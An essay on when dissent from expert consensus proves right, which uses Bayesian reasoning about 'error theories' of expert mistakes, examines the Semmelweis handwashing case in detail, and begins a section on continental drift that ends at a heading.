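# Vindicated scientific dissent and the explanations of why the experts were wrong

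## What a theory of expert error is and how past cases can test one

Vindicated scientific dissent occurs when someone rejects the prevailing expert view, fails to persuade the experts of the time, and later turns out to have been right. Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor in Vienna, argued in 1847 that doctors' hands spread childbed fever through the maternity ward. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents move. In the 1980s, the Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. Before 2008, some critics warned that banks' risk models understated the chance of very large losses. People who disagree with experts often cite these cases, usually in popular versions that historians have since revised.

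The names of vindicated dissenters prove little by themselves, since nobody doubts that experts are sometimes wrong. It would be useful to know whether anyone could have told that the experts were wrong in a particular case, and why, before the evidence settled the matter.

An *error theory* is an explanation of why the experts would hold a view even if it were false. (Philosophers of ethics use the same phrase for an unrelated position about moral claims.) Suppose three plumbers look at a damp patch on a bedroom wall and all blame condensation, while the owner blames a leaking pipe. She points out that the patch spreads whenever somebody showers upstairs. That is a *first-order argument*, because it is about the wall and not the plumbers. She would be offering an error theory if she added that the plumbers all called on days when nobody had showered, so they would have seen nothing odd even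 if the pipe did leak.

Some error theories point to a *specific fault*, a single defect that others can check. For example, all three plumbers may have used the same model of damp meter, which reads only the outer centimetre of plaster. A *general explanation* appeals to dogma, vanity, conformity or incentives without naming a particular defect in the evidence, for example that plumbers hate to contradict each other. *Vindication* occurs when the relevant experts later accept the dissenter's main claim, on evidence that does not depend on the dissenter. The owner is vindicated if an electrician opens the wall to run a cable, finds a split pipe, and the plumbers agree that the water came from there, but not if she only wins over her neighbours.

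### The demand for an explanation

Good first-order arguments are not enough, because an outsider often cannot tell a good argument from one that merely sounds good. In *how confident should you be*, published on Econlib, Scott Sumner (2022) imagines reading an article against the theory of evolution whose objections he cannot answer. He would still not accept it, because roughly 99% of scientists support evolution and presumably have reasons for rejecting the article that he does not know. He would be more impressed by contrarians about climate change if they also explained why mainstream climatologists reject their view and why that rejection is mistaken. Sumner, an economist, holds himself to the same standard. He opposes government deposit insurance in the United States only because he believes he understands why most of his colleagues favour it.

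A dissenter could meet Sumner's requirement with first-order arguments alone, by learning the experts' case and answering it. The demand for an error theory also requires her to explain why people who know more than she does are not satisfied with her answer. Young (2025) points out in *trust the experts* that a popular complaint, that a field systematically ignores some factor, does not explain this, because it only restates the contrarian claim that the factor matters and the mainstream is wrong to think otherwise. All models leave things out, and experts argue among themselves about which omissions are harmless, so the dissenter needs a further reason to think that they got this one wrong.

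The philosopher Bryan Frances listed the explanations that specialists in philosophy give for holding a minority view, and Klier quotes the list in *Reason Trumps All*. They say that they have conclusive evidence that the others lack or misjudge, that the very best specialists agree with them, that their apparent opponents do not really disagree, that some bias or selection effect has distorted the field, or that they are better judges of the question. Frances concludes that such explanations are rarely true and that people are rarely rational in believing them. Klier objects that "rarely" leaves room for exceptions. That is true, but everyone who holds a minority view can hope to be an exception. Frances was also writing about specialists, and a layperson is in a weaker position than they are.

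*Epistemic modesty* is the view that one should give one's own reasoning little extra weight when experts or peers disagree with it. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) defends a strong form of this view. In his example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges who have shared all their reasons, but Adam is 80% confident that a tree is an oak and Beatrice only 40%. An onlooker who knows nothing about trees would do best, over many such disagreements, to split the difference at 60%. Adam and Beatrice know that they are equals, so they should do the same. When one party is an expert, nearly all the weight should go to the expert's view, which Lewis compares to trusting an atomic clock over a sundial. He asks anyone who explains the experts away, "How are you better?" An amateur who shows that economists have ideological biases still has no reason to favour his own judgement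 if he has the same biases and knows less economics. Lewis grants that mavericks are sometimes right, but he thinks modesty is still better on balance because they are more often wrong.

In the same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI and decision theory, attacked modesty as a family of views in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), without singling out Lewis. He asks whether anyone who spots an institution's mistake can gain by correcting it. In the stock market thousands of people can, so a layperson who thinks he has found a mispriced share should doubt himself. Yudkowsky had also read economics bloggers, including Sumner, who thought the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, and a friend asked how he could claim to know. He answered that no outsider could profit by correcting the Bank and that its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, so it would be no great surprise if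 they were wrong. Scott Alexander, in *Book Review: Inadequate Equilibria*, illustrates the incentive with invented scores. A central banker who keeps money tight gets +10 if the economy booms and 0 if it collapses. One who loosens also gets +10 for a boom but −10 for a collapse, so loosening risks a worse penalty for no extra reward. Soon after Yudkowsky's exchange with his friend, the Bank, under a new governor, began creating money on a huge scale, and Yudkowsky reports that real growth of 2.3% followed.

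The example is weaker than it looks, because Yudkowsky records that Nobel laureates had already criticised the Bank, so a modest reader could have reached his conclusion by deferring to a different set of experts. One spurt of growth after one change of policy is also weak evidence. A reader who commented on the chapter pointed out that between 1992 and 2007 Japan's output per working-age adult grew by 1.4% a year, against 2.0% in the United States, a gap too small to call a catastrophe. Scott Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, accepts the general rule that a random blogger may well be right about the Bank of Japan but almost certainly not about the price of IBM shares. Alexander liked most of the book but thought that Yudkowsky never addressed how useful modesty is. For example, Alexander's father left every time-share presentation convinced that he should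 buy, and was right to distrust that conviction. Philosophers and bloggers still disagree about these questions, and much of their disagreement depends on how likely experts of a given kind are to reject a true claim.

### What an error theory does to the odds

Bayes' rule gives the place of that quantity. The rule tells a reasoner how far to revise a probability on learning something new, and in this case the new fact is that the experts reject the claim. "Reject" need not mean that every one of them does. Dellsén, in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, separates unanimity, where virtually no expert disagrees, from consensus, where a non-negligible share of them disagree or are unsure, and consensus is the usual situation. In odds form, with the upright bar standing for "given that", the rule is:

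posterior odds = prior odds × P(experts reject | claim true) / P(experts reject | claim false)

Suppose a reader would give a claim a 20% chance of being true before hearing from any expert, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose also that the experts would reject the claim with probability 0.95 if it were false and 0.1 if it were true. When they reject it, the reader multiplies the prior odds by the fraction 0.1/0.95, about 0.105. The posterior odds are then about 0.026, or a probability of about 2.6%. If the dissenter's error theory convinces the reader that the experts would have rejected the claim with probability 0.6 even if it were true, the fraction rises to about 0.63 and the posterior probability to about 13.6%.

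So the claim is about five times as probable as before, but still probably false. An error theory weakens the evidence against a claim without adding evidence for it. Finding out that the damp meter reads only the outer centimetre makes the plumbers' verdict less reliable, but it is not evidence of water in the wall. Even if an error theory showed that the plumbers would have blamed condensation with probability 0.95 whether or not the claim was true, the reader would only return to 20%, the probability before the verdict.

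Expert rejection would raise the probability of a claim above its starting point only if the experts were *more* likely to reject the claim if it were true than if it were false. Lewis finds it hard to think of fields where this is so. Even a drug company that cares only about getting results that favour its product can get them more easily when the drug works.

The figure of 0.6 also depends on the reader being sure of the error theory. If she gives it an even chance, the right figure is 0.35, halfway between 0.1 and 0.6, and the posterior is 8.4%. One reason to prefer a specific fault to a general explanation is that it is easier to test. Anybody can test the meter, and the result would move her probability for the theory close to 0 or 1. It is much less clear how to test whether vanity influenced the plumbers.

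The remaining support for the claim must come from first-order evidence. The last column of the table shows how strong that evidence must be to bring the claim to even odds, measured by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

| P(experts reject, claim true) | Posterior probability | First-order evidence needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10: no error theory | 2.6% | 38 times likelier |
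| 0.35: error theory with an even chance of being right | 8.4% | 11 times |
| 0.60: error theory accepted in full | 13.6% | 6.3 times |
| 0.95: experts' verdict carries no information | 20% | 4 times |

A dissenter with a good error theory can win with much less evidence, but she still needs some. That evidence must not already be included in the 20%, or she counts it twice. If the experts have looked at it and remained unmoved, their reaction is further evidence that she must put through the same formula. Lewis recommends that anyone who believes he has a decisive new consideration publish it, and think less of it if the experts hardly change their views. This is good advice unless the error theory is true, in which case the experts might have remained unmoved however good the consideration was.

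### Questions to put to a past case

In a live dispute nobody can observe how experts treat a true claim of that kind, because whether the claim is true is the very thing in dispute. In an old dispute the answer is in. That makes the old cases useful, provided one asks the same things of each:

1. What did the experts believe, and why?
2. What could the dissenter show at that date?
3. What explanation of the experts' error did anyone offer?
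4. Was that explanation stated at the time, available at the time, or known only later?

An explanation of expert error has to consider both what the experts believed and what evidence the dissenter could offer. A dissenter can be right on poor evidence, and experts who reject the claim may have judged the available evidence well. If they did, the best explanation of their error is that the decisive evidence did not yet exist, and a contemporary could not have found fault with their judgment.

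The timing matters because an explanation that nobody could have given before the vindication can't help people who have to judge a dissent before then. An error theory was *stated at the time* if someone put it on record before the vindication. The damp wall owner's theory qualifies if she wrote to the plumbers about their meter before the electrician came. A theory was *available at the time* if its supporting facts were in print by then but nobody had drawn the conclusion, as when the manual gave the meter's range but no one had opened it. It was *known only later* if it rests on facts that people discovered after the vindication or through it, as when the hole in the wall reveals a layer of foil that had been blocking the readings.

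Sorting a historical case in this way is harder than it sounds, above all for explanations that were available but that nobody stated. Every body of evidence has defects, and most of them do no harm. The plumbers also called in the morning, skipped the floorboards and trusted an old plan of the pipes. Once the wall is open, the shallow meter stands out and everyone forgets the rest. It is therefore not enough to find the relevant fact in an old journal. One has to ask whether a reader of that journal, who did not know how things would end, had any reason to pick this defect over the harmless ones. A dissenter who complained about everything will have complained about the right thing too, and his admirers will quote that sentence. (They are also less likely to quote the many dissenters who were simply wrong.)

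Dates are also a problem because experts change their minds at different times. Someone who names a fault partway through the shift may be reacting to the new evidence rather than anticipating it. Memoirs are worse, since the writer already knows which of his old suspicions proved right. A publication dated before the shift is much better evidence than a recollection from after it.

Hindsight can bias even the choice of who counts as an expert. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s who asks whether a vastly more powerful explosive will soon be developed. Specialists in explosives would generally have said no, and the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. A historian who knows about the atomic bomb can say that the experts were wrong or that they were right, depending on which group he counts as the experts. Lewis admits that defenders of modesty can make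 the same kind of choice to help their rule succeed in historical cases. In each case, then, one has to decide whose rejection counts by asking whom people at the time considered competent to judge, not who turned out to be right.

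## Handwashing and childbed fever, 1847 to the 1880s

People in the 1840s would have deferred to professors of obstetrics on childbed fever, and nearly all of those professors rejected what Semmelweis taught. Historians have since gone back to the hospital's figures and to what his critics wrote, and neither fits the familiar story very well. In that story, Semmelweis proved that doctors were killing their patients with dirty hands, and his proud colleagues refused to wash. The New York Review of Books draws the usual moral from it, that eminence and authority "could breed crass stupidity and bitter jealousy".

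### The two clinics

Childbed fever is an infection that enters the body after a birth and spreads through the blood. The free maternity hospital in Vienna had two clinics. A decree of October 1840 sent all the medical students, who were men, to Clinic 1 and all the student midwives to Clinic 2. Patients had little choice of clinic, because admissions alternated between the two, usually every 24 hours. In his book *The Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever* (1861), Semmelweis counted 1,989 deaths among 20,042 births (9.9%) in Clinic 1 from 1841 to 1846, and 691 among 17,791 (3.9%) in Clinic 2. The real gap was probably wider, because in bad months Clinic 1 sent its sick to the general hospital, which recorded their deaths in its own figures.

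Many physicians blamed miasma (bad air) or "atmospheric-cosmic-telluric" influences, a vaguely defined state of the weather, the heavens and the earth that could affect whole regions. Others suspected overcrowding, fear, offended modesty, or rough examinations by male students. Semmelweis, who became assistant in Clinic 1 (roughly a chief resident) in July 1846, tested these ideas by comparing the two clinics. Both had the same weather. Women in Clinic 1 gave birth on their backs and women in Clinic 2 on their sides, so he turned his own patients on their sides, without success. A priest on his way to the dying rang a bell as he passed through Clinic 1. Semmelweis persuaded him to silence the bell and take another route, but this made no difference. The authorities had also made the two clinics exchange wards, and the high death rate moved with Clinic 1.

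Some of these eliminations were weaker than textbooks suggest. Scholl (2012), in *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case*, points to Eduard Lumpe, a former doctor at the hospital, who argued in 1845 that epidemic influences combined with local conditions. This could explain why mortality differed between two clinics in the same hospital. Semmelweis therefore drew up a table of the best and worst mortality for each calendar month over seven years, to show that every month had been healthy in some years and deadly in others. He used other tables to dismiss overcrowding as a cause, but he seems to have been wrong to do so. Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated his data without the years in which Clinic 1 was sending its sick elsewhere, and found that crowded months did have higher mortality.

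In March 1847 Jakob Kolletschka, the professor of forensic medicine, died after a student pricked his finger with a knife during an autopsy. His body showed the same inflammations as the bodies of women who had died of childbed fever. Semmelweis inferred that Kolletschka had died of the same disease, and that in both cases particles from a corpse had entered the blood. Doctors and students came to Clinic 1 from the dissecting room, while the midwives of Clinic 2 did not dissect. Washing with soap left the smell of the corpse on the hands, so in mid-May Semmelweis made everyone wash in a chlorine solution.

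The idea also explained some older puzzles. Women in Clinic 1 who had long labours almost always died, and he estimated that a woman whose first stage of labour lasted three days underwent at least thirty internal examinations. Women who gave birth in the street on the way to the hospital seldom fell ill, and the students had little reason to examine them.

### The fall before the washing

The recalculated figures for Clinic 1 divide the deaths in each period by the number of women admitted.

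| Period | Circumstances | Deaths / admissions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1840 to October 1846 | No chlorine | 2,117 / 18,793 | 11.3% |
| November 1846 to March 1847 | No chlorine, different assistant | 75 / 1,523 | 4.9% |
| April 1847 | No chlorine, Semmelweis back | 57 / 312 | 18.3% |
| May 1847 | Washing starts mid-month | 36 / 294 | 12.2% |
| June 1847 to February 1849 | Chlorine washing | 122 / 6,189 | 2.0% |

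Mortality fell from 11.3% in the first row to 2.0% in the last, but it had already fallen to 4.9% during a five-month period before anyone used chlorine, and it was lower still in the later part of that period. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, correct a probable misprint in Semmelweis's table for February 1847 (912 births should be 312), which gives 120 deaths among 1,534 births from January to May. Leaving out April and May gives 27 deaths among 928 births, or 2.9%. Clinic 1's mortality was about the same in the first seven months of washing, June to December, with 56 deaths among 1,841 births, or 3.0%.

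The apparent benefit of washing depends heavily on the baseline. Washing appears to have saved about nine women in every hundred compared with the long-run average, three compared with November to March, and sixteen compared with April 1847. Ferdinand von Hebra, a friend of Semmelweis who announced the discovery in December 1847, compared a death rate of 18% before washing with 2.45% after. *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (Kadar and Croft, 2020) points out that he used only April and May, when mortality was very high, to represent the whole period before washing.

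Semmelweis's answer was that his predecessor, Dr Breit, took back the post of assistant from late October 1846 until 20 March 1847, and Breit and his students rarely went to autopsies. Semmelweis dissected more than almost any other obstetrician, and when he returned, deaths rose again, as one would expect if corpses were the source. Stang and colleagues liken the episode to a test in which a doctor withdraws a suspect drug, gives it again and watches for the symptoms. Semmelweis's explanation is weaker because he can only have thought of it afterwards, having had no theory about corpses until the spring of 1847.

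In January 1849 Josef Skoda, a prominent Vienna physician, proposed a commission to investigate the discovery. Its tasks included tabulating deaths by month and listing the assistants and students in order of service, which it could have compared with the autopsy reports. Most of the professors on the committee agreed, but Johann Klein, the head of Clinic 1, did not. Sinclair (1909) relates in *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine* that Klein and his allies had enough official influence to prevent the inquiry.

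Clinic 2 offers another check, because its staff did not wash in chlorine while Semmelweis was assistant in Clinic 1. In 1848, 45 of 3,556 women died in Clinic 1 and 43 of 3,219 in Clinic 2, about 1.3% in each. Clinic 2's rate had also fallen, from 3.9%, and whatever lowered it may also have helped Clinic 1. But Clinic 1's rate fell by about 8.7 percentage points and Clinic 2's by only 2.5, so a generally good year does not explain roughly six points of Clinic 1's improvement. Hidden deaths are also an unlikely explanation. Stang and colleagues calculate that another 360 Clinic 1 patients would have had to die in other wards in 1848, eight times the number of deaths the clinic reported. They could not adjust for differences in the women's health, since nobody recorded it on admission. Clinic 1 had a bad reputation in the city, and healthier women may have found it easier to wait for one of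 Clinic 2's admission days.

The hospital's longer history also fits the theory, though not perfectly. From 1784 to 1822 the median yearly mortality was 0.8%. Mortality rose after 1823, when Klein became professor and introduced the dissection of corpses into teaching, and it reached 12.1% across both clinics in 1842. The separation of the students fits less neatly. In 1839, when both clinics taught men and women, mortality was 5.4% in the first and 4.5% in the second. In 1840 it was already about 9% in the first and less than 3% in the second, although the decree came only in October of that year.

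The figures are good evidence that handwashing saved lives, but the comparisons between clinics are stronger evidence than the drop in mortality after May 1847.

### One cause for every case

In October 1847 the daily rounds in Clinic 1 began with a woman who had a discharging cancer of the womb. The examiners washed with soap alone after touching her, and eleven of the next twelve women in labour died. In November another outbreak occurred around a patient with a rotting knee, and Semmelweis concluded that the stench had carried the infection through the air. Matter from living patients could evidently cause childbed fever, as matter from corpses did. He ordered chlorine washing between examinations and isolated patients like these two.

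Within a few years Semmelweis had broadened his claim. According to Carter (1985), in *Ignaz Semmelweis, Carl Mayrhofer, and the Rise of Germ Theory*, he probably first said in a lecture of May 1850 that *every* case of childbed fever comes from the absorption of decaying animal-organic matter. He thought hands usually carried this matter, but that instruments, bed linen, sponges and air could carry it too. He also thought that in some women it formed inside the body from remains of the afterbirth, which he called self-infection. His book made this cause part of the definition of childbed fever, so a fever after childbirth with any other cause did not count as childbed fever.

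Bacteriologists later confirmed much of this. The infection enters through the wounds of childbirth, it is the same kind of illness that killed Kolletschka, hands spread it, and chlorine helps to stop it. They also kept the form of Semmelweis's claim, in which a disease is defined by one necessary cause present in every case. He knew that a necessary cause need not be sufficient, since some of his experimental rabbits stayed well. But he was wrong about the cause itself, which he thought was decaying matter that entered the body and made the patient's blood decompose. Bacteria cause the disease, and decaying matter is dangerous because bacteria live in it.

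Semmelweis's opponent Carl Braun was nearer the truth in one respect, because he considered living organisms as a cause. In 1855 Braun suggested that many cases arose when the germs of microscopic parasites drifted through the air into patients' wounds. He was wrong about the usual route. Semmelweis dismissed this part of Braun's account as "chaos" and did not discuss the germs.

### The clinic after Semmelweis left

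Klein did not renew Semmelweis's contract, and in March 1849 Braun replaced him as assistant. Semmelweis left for Budapest in October 1850. In most versions of the story, doctors in Vienna then stopped washing their hands and deaths among the women rose again.

The death figures in *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract* (Jadraque and Carter, 2017) are hard to reconcile with Semmelweis's accusation that Braun had abandoned the chlorine. From April 1849 to December 1853, Clinic 1 had 66 more deaths than it would have had at Semmelweis's average rate of 2.2%. A return to the 1846 level would have meant about 2,200 more. In Braun's best twelve months, 45 of 3,810 women died, or 1.2%, about the same as Semmelweis's result for 1848. Braun wrote that he supervised the washing strictly and extended it to Clinic 2. He also wanted to bar students from examining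 any woman on a day when they had touched a corpse.

Lynøe and colleagues give a less favorable account, in which staff washed their hands half-heartedly and mortality peaked at 9.1% in 1854. This conflicts less than it seems to with Jadraque and Carter's account, because their series stops at the end of 1853, when Braun's time as assistant ended. The reported figure for 1858 is 2.05%, so the relapse did not last.

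Braun argued against Semmelweis for the rest of his career. If he also kept up the handwashing for years, then something other than disbelief in it divided them, and an explanation of the rejection has to allow for this.

### Why the experts were not persuaded

The best-known explanation is wounded vanity. It gave psychology the term *Semmelweis reflex*, which Sutton (2017), in *Expert Skeptics Suckered Again*, defines as a reflex-like tendency to reject new evidence because it contradicts established norms or beliefs. The case has since appeared in computer models of conformity. The explanation has some merit for Klein. He had introduced the dissections himself, so if Semmelweis was right, Klein had a large share in the deaths, and he helped block the commission. He also had other motives. Jadraque and Carter describe a struggle, around the time of the revolutions of 1848, between the older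 professors and younger ones such as Skoda, who used Semmelweis's success against Klein.

Vanity explains the other critics much less well. Doctors in Paris or Copenhagen had no part in Klein's quarrels. Carter noted in the Hungarian journal *Orvostörténeti közlemények* (1982) that several early critics, among them James Young Simpson in Britain and Wilhelm Scanzoni in Germany, complained only that Semmelweis's views were unoriginal. They had a point, since Alexander Gordon in Aberdeen and Oliver Wendell Holmes in Boston had already suspected that birth attendants carried the disease. But it would be an odd complaint from someone who couldn't bear to hear the idea. Braun had plenty of pride at stake, yet he continued to wash his hands.

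Some writers blame Semmelweis's character instead. The surgeon Sherwin Nuland accused him of a passionate arrogance that offended everyone. The open letters he published in the early 1860s are offensive, but by then his opponents had been rejecting his views for a decade. People who had known him in Vienna remembered him as genial and good company, and Jadraque and Carter doubt that his manners mattered much in those years.

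Another common explanation is that Skoda, in a lecture to the Academy of Sciences in October 1849, praised the discovery but named only corpses as the source of infection, so critics could refute the theory by pointing to outbreaks in places where nobody dissected. Some doctors did misunderstand the theory this way. In 1855 Braun still thought Semmelweis was talking mainly about corpses, and Sinclair tells of an obstetrician called Martin who made the same mistake and then believed he had discovered the wider version himself. But the correct version was in print before Skoda spoke. In April 1849 Friedrich Wieger, a Strasbourg obstetrician who had visited Vienna when the washing began, published an article that included the case of a midwife who had infected many women with a dirty sponge. Kadar and Croft conclude that Skoda's omission cannot have been the main reason for the rejection. Later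 events support this conclusion, because critics who understood the wider claim also rejected it.

The explanation that Semmelweis published late has the same difficulty. He did not publish his book until October 1860, thirteen years after the discovery, and a prompt and clear account would surely have helped him. But Carter finds that the response to the book was much the same as the response to his 1850 lecture. About ten publications a year mentioned or discussed him between 1861 and 1864, so the medical world had not forgotten him.

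Lynøe and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that Semmelweis's friends published too early. The results for 1847 included the autumn outbreaks, which he had not yet learned to prevent, so they looked unimpressive. That is plausible for the first reports. But Lynøe and colleagues are wrong to say that the far better results for 1848 stayed unpublished until 1861, because Wieger had printed them in 1849.

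The philosopher Dana Tulodziecki offers a simpler answer in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* (2013). She argues that Semmelweis was not the excellent reasoner philosophers had taken him for, so there is no great puzzle about why people rejected his views. Kadar and Croft quote one of her reasons, that he had already insisted twice, without success, that he had found the only cause of the disease. They reply that he never published those earlier versions, and Carter's dating of the universal claim to 1850 supports them. Her general verdict is harder to dismiss, because he was wrong about overcrowding, rejected the idea of germs, and protected his main claim by making it true by definition. Still, he reasoned well about where the infection came from, and his comparisons between the clinics were better than anything his opponents produced, though he reasoned rather badly about whether it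 could ever have another source.

Kadar and Croft begin their own explanation with how readers responded to Wieger's article. Wieger reported between 238 and 521 deaths a year in Clinic 1 before handwashing began and 45 in 1848. In 1850 an editorial writer for the *Gazette médicale de Paris* answered that the timing did not prove handwashing was responsible, and that the fall could have had some quite different cause, given the "capricious and singular fluctuations of epidemics". Klein had raised the same objection in Vienna, and a Professor Levy in Copenhagen also thought the numbers were due to chance.

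One editorial and the opinions of two professors are weak evidence for Kadar and Croft's view that this was the dominant objection in Europe, but the objection was reasonable. Mortality in Clinic 1 had fallen below 3% in early 1847 without any washing, and doctors did not yet have the statistical methods to distinguish a treatment's effect from chance. Semmelweis seems to have taken the objection seriously, because he then experimented on rabbits to show that the matter he was washing off could cause the disease. In the first series, seven of nine animals showed changes like those in the dead women. A second series the following summer gave ambiguous results, and Wieger's own attempts failed.

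The objection does not explain the continued disagreement in the 1860s, though. According to Carter, reviewers of the book all accepted by then that decaying matter could cause childbed fever and that chlorine was useful against such cases, but almost all of them denied that decaying matter caused *every* case.

Uppsala University's *Why did doctors refuse to wash their hands?* (2025), a summary of work by Lynøe and colleagues, explains that the theory behind handwashing seemed strange because there was no germ theory to make sense of it. The article itself appeals to Thomas Kuhn, who held that scientists judge evidence from within a shared framework, or paradigm. Put so broadly, this explanation is not much more informative than blaming the doctors' vanity, since any rejected idea clashes with something people already believe.

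Carter's version is more precise. Physicians of the time defined a disease by its symptoms or by the damage they found at autopsy. A fever or an inflamed abdomen can have many causes, so childbed fever, defined that way, had to have many causes too. Braun listed thirty, including chilling, emotional upset and mistakes in diet, with "cadaverous infection" at number 28. To a reader who thought this way, Semmelweis had simply redefined the disease to exclude the cases he could not explain, and one early critic called it a verbal trick. The critic was right by the definitions then in use, and Carter agrees that they made Semmelweis's claim that every case had the same cause false. The best reason to change the definitions came later, when researchers discovered particular microbes in particular diseases.

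The experts resisted two claims, for different reasons. At first they doubted that washing had caused the fall in deaths, but those doubts had mostly gone by 1861. They went on rejecting the claim about a single cause because it made little sense within their idea of what a disease was.

### How Semmelweis explained his opponents' error

Semmelweis gave his own explanation of why the experts were wrong before his vindication, mainly in the book and the open letters that followed it. Most of it was general. He wrote that Braun had compiled other people's opinions without understanding them. In a letter that Sinclair reprints, he told one professor to accept the doctrine if he wanted to save what remained of his reputation, and wrote of "homicide" in the man's new hospital. He remarked that a treatise against him had won a prize from the medical faculty at Würzburg, to which Scanzoni belonged.

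These explanations are poor. Braun had understood enough to keep mortality low, and a man who fears for his reputation may still have a good objection. Semmelweis had a stronger case when he complained that higher authorities had stopped the commission, and that people had obstructed his efforts to publish figures because the figures might be used to denounce individuals. That explains why some of the evidence was missing, but not why physicians elsewhere were unconvinced by the evidence they had.

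Semmelweis also identified the point of disagreement in an essay on the English physicians. They accepted decaying matter as one cause of childbed fever among several, while he thought it was the only one. But he treated their view as simply wrong and did not ask why competent people would expect a disease to have many causes.

Deaths in Clinic 1 peaked every winter, and many physicians took this as a sign of atmospheric influence. Semmelweis replied that more students attended in winter, and that they then practised surgery on corpses before the four o'clock ward round, whereas in summer they waited for the cool of the evening. If he was right, his colleagues would have seen a seasonal pattern whether or not the atmosphere had anything to do with the disease. This was a specific fault in their reasoning, and anyone with the clinic's timetable could have looked into it. Stang and colleagues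 confirm the seasonal pattern, with a mid-December peak about twice the level of the low point, but this does not show that the timetable was the whole cause. Semmelweis's reply also answered only one argument for the atmospheric theory and did not address the belief that diseases have many causes.

### Mayrhofer, Pasteur and Lister

Opinion began to shift while Semmelweis was still alive, partly because of work in Braun's own clinic. In 1862 Braun hired Carl Mayrhofer as an assistant, encouraged him to look for the cause of childbed fever, offered to pay for the work himself and got him a better microscope. Mayrhofer found micro-organisms in the uterine discharges of more than a hundred patients, living and dead. He grew them in a sugar solution, filtered them out and injected them into rabbits, which died with similar changes. At first he thought, like Braun, that the organisms travelled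 mainly through the air. By 1865 he had concluded that the examining finger usually carried them and that they were present in every case. He never mentioned Semmelweis in print, perhaps because his career depended on Braun.

Joseph Späth, who ran the midwives' clinic and had opposed Semmelweis, changed his mind in 1864 after going through the hospital's statistics himself. He wrote that every obstetrician now believed Semmelweis was right, whatever they might say in public. He was exaggerating, but hardly anyone objected when a speaker defended the infection theory before the Berlin obstetrical society in 1868. Semmelweis had died in an asylum in August 1865. Braun held out much longer, and in his 1881 textbook he still attributed the infection to dried vegetable matter in the air.

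Louis Pasteur identified the agent about thirty years after the first chlorine washing, when he cultured the bacterium now called *Streptococcus pyogenes* from the blood of a woman with childbed fever. He and Robert Koch drew on work that discussed Mayrhofer's findings, though neither named Mayrhofer or Semmelweis. Their evidence did not depend on Semmelweis's tables, so it vindicates his claim that a transmissible agent from outside caused the disease, but not his claim that the agent was decaying matter.

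The practice won general acceptance through surgery. Joseph Lister, a British surgeon, used antiseptics to prevent infection after operations, and by 1870 he had reported significantly fewer deaths than before. His evidence was also a before-and-after comparison, of only 75 patients, yet surgeons soon adopted his method. Lynøe and colleagues suggest that it met less resistance because Lister targeted the air above the wound, which fitted the views of people who still believed in miasmas. Lister admired Semmelweis but said that Semmelweis had not influenced him, according to *Searching for Semmelweis*. When obstetricians adopted antisepsis towards the end of the century, deaths from childbed fever in maternity hospitals fell steeply.

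## Continental drift, 1912 to 1968

Semmelweis could count the deaths on a ward, but nobody could watch a continent move, so both sides in the dispute over continental drift had to argue from maps, fossils, old glacial debris and the physics of rock. The familiar story is that Alfred Wegener had the evidence and geologists laughed at him because he was a meteorologist who could not say what pushed the continents. NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* adds that the abuse kept him from a professorship at any German university, and that Graz, in Austria, appointed him in 1924.

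Some of the attacks were harsh, but many scientists took the idea seriously. In the second edition of *Die Entstehung der Kontinente und Ozeane*, Wegener (1920) complained about the tone of some critics but also reported that several well-known specialists had responded with interest, some with unreserved approval. Translations of the third edition appeared in Russian, English, French, Spanish and Swedish. In 1923 the Carnegie Institution of Washington paid for Alexander du Toit, a South African geologist, to compare the rocks of South America with those of his own country.

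### Coasts, fossils and ice

In *The Origin of Continents and Oceans*, the English text of his last edition (1929), Wegener recalls that the idea of continental drift came to him in 1910, when he noticed on a world map how well the two coasts of the Atlantic match. The Geological Society's *100 years of mobilism* quotes his remark at the time that the match is even better at the edge of the deep sea. Others had noticed the matching coasts before him, including the mapmaker Abraham Ortelius in 1596. Wegener thought the idea improbable and dropped it until 1911, when he came across a report on fossils that pointed to a former land connection between Brazil and Africa. In January 1912 he told a meeting of geologists in Frankfurt that the continents had once been joined and had since moved apart.

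Geologists did not dispute the fossils. Those of *Mesosaurus*, a small reptile that lived in fresh or brackish water, occur only in southern Africa and South America, and those of the seed plant *Glossopteris* occur on all the southern continents and in India. According to O'Hara's *Continental Drift* (2018), geologists had inferred from such finds as early as the 1870s that Africa, India and Australia were once connected. Wegener used a table in which the palaeontologist Theodor Arldt had recorded the views of twenty scientists as if they were votes. Most thought that land had joined South America to Africa until the Cretaceous, the last age of the dinosaurs.

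Rocks also matched across the Atlantic. A belt of folded mountains runs out to sea at the Cape of Good Hope, and a similar belt of similar age begins near Buenos Aires. The physicist James Trefil objects that each side of an ocean has so many rock formations that a few would match by chance. His objection is fair for a single mountain belt but weaker against du Toit's 1927 report that whole sequences of layers occurred in the same order on both sides.

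Ancient climates were the hardest evidence to explain without continental drift. Around 300 million years ago, ice sheets left scratched bedrock and glacial debris in South America, southern Africa, India and Australia. If the continents had never moved, the South Pole could not have been near all these places. Wegener placed the pole at the most favourable point, in the ocean south-east of Africa, but some of the ice would still have been only about ten degrees from the equator. Coal forests were growing in Europe and North America during the same ice age. If the southern continents had been packed together around southern Africa, the ice would have covered a single region near the pole.

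Critics answered this too, by pointing to a bed near Boston that appeared to be glacial debris of the same age, in a place that Wegener's map put close to the equator. Geologists have since dated the bed to nearly 600 million years ago, so it is irrelevant to the question, but nobody knew this in the 1920s.

### Why a continent cannot sink

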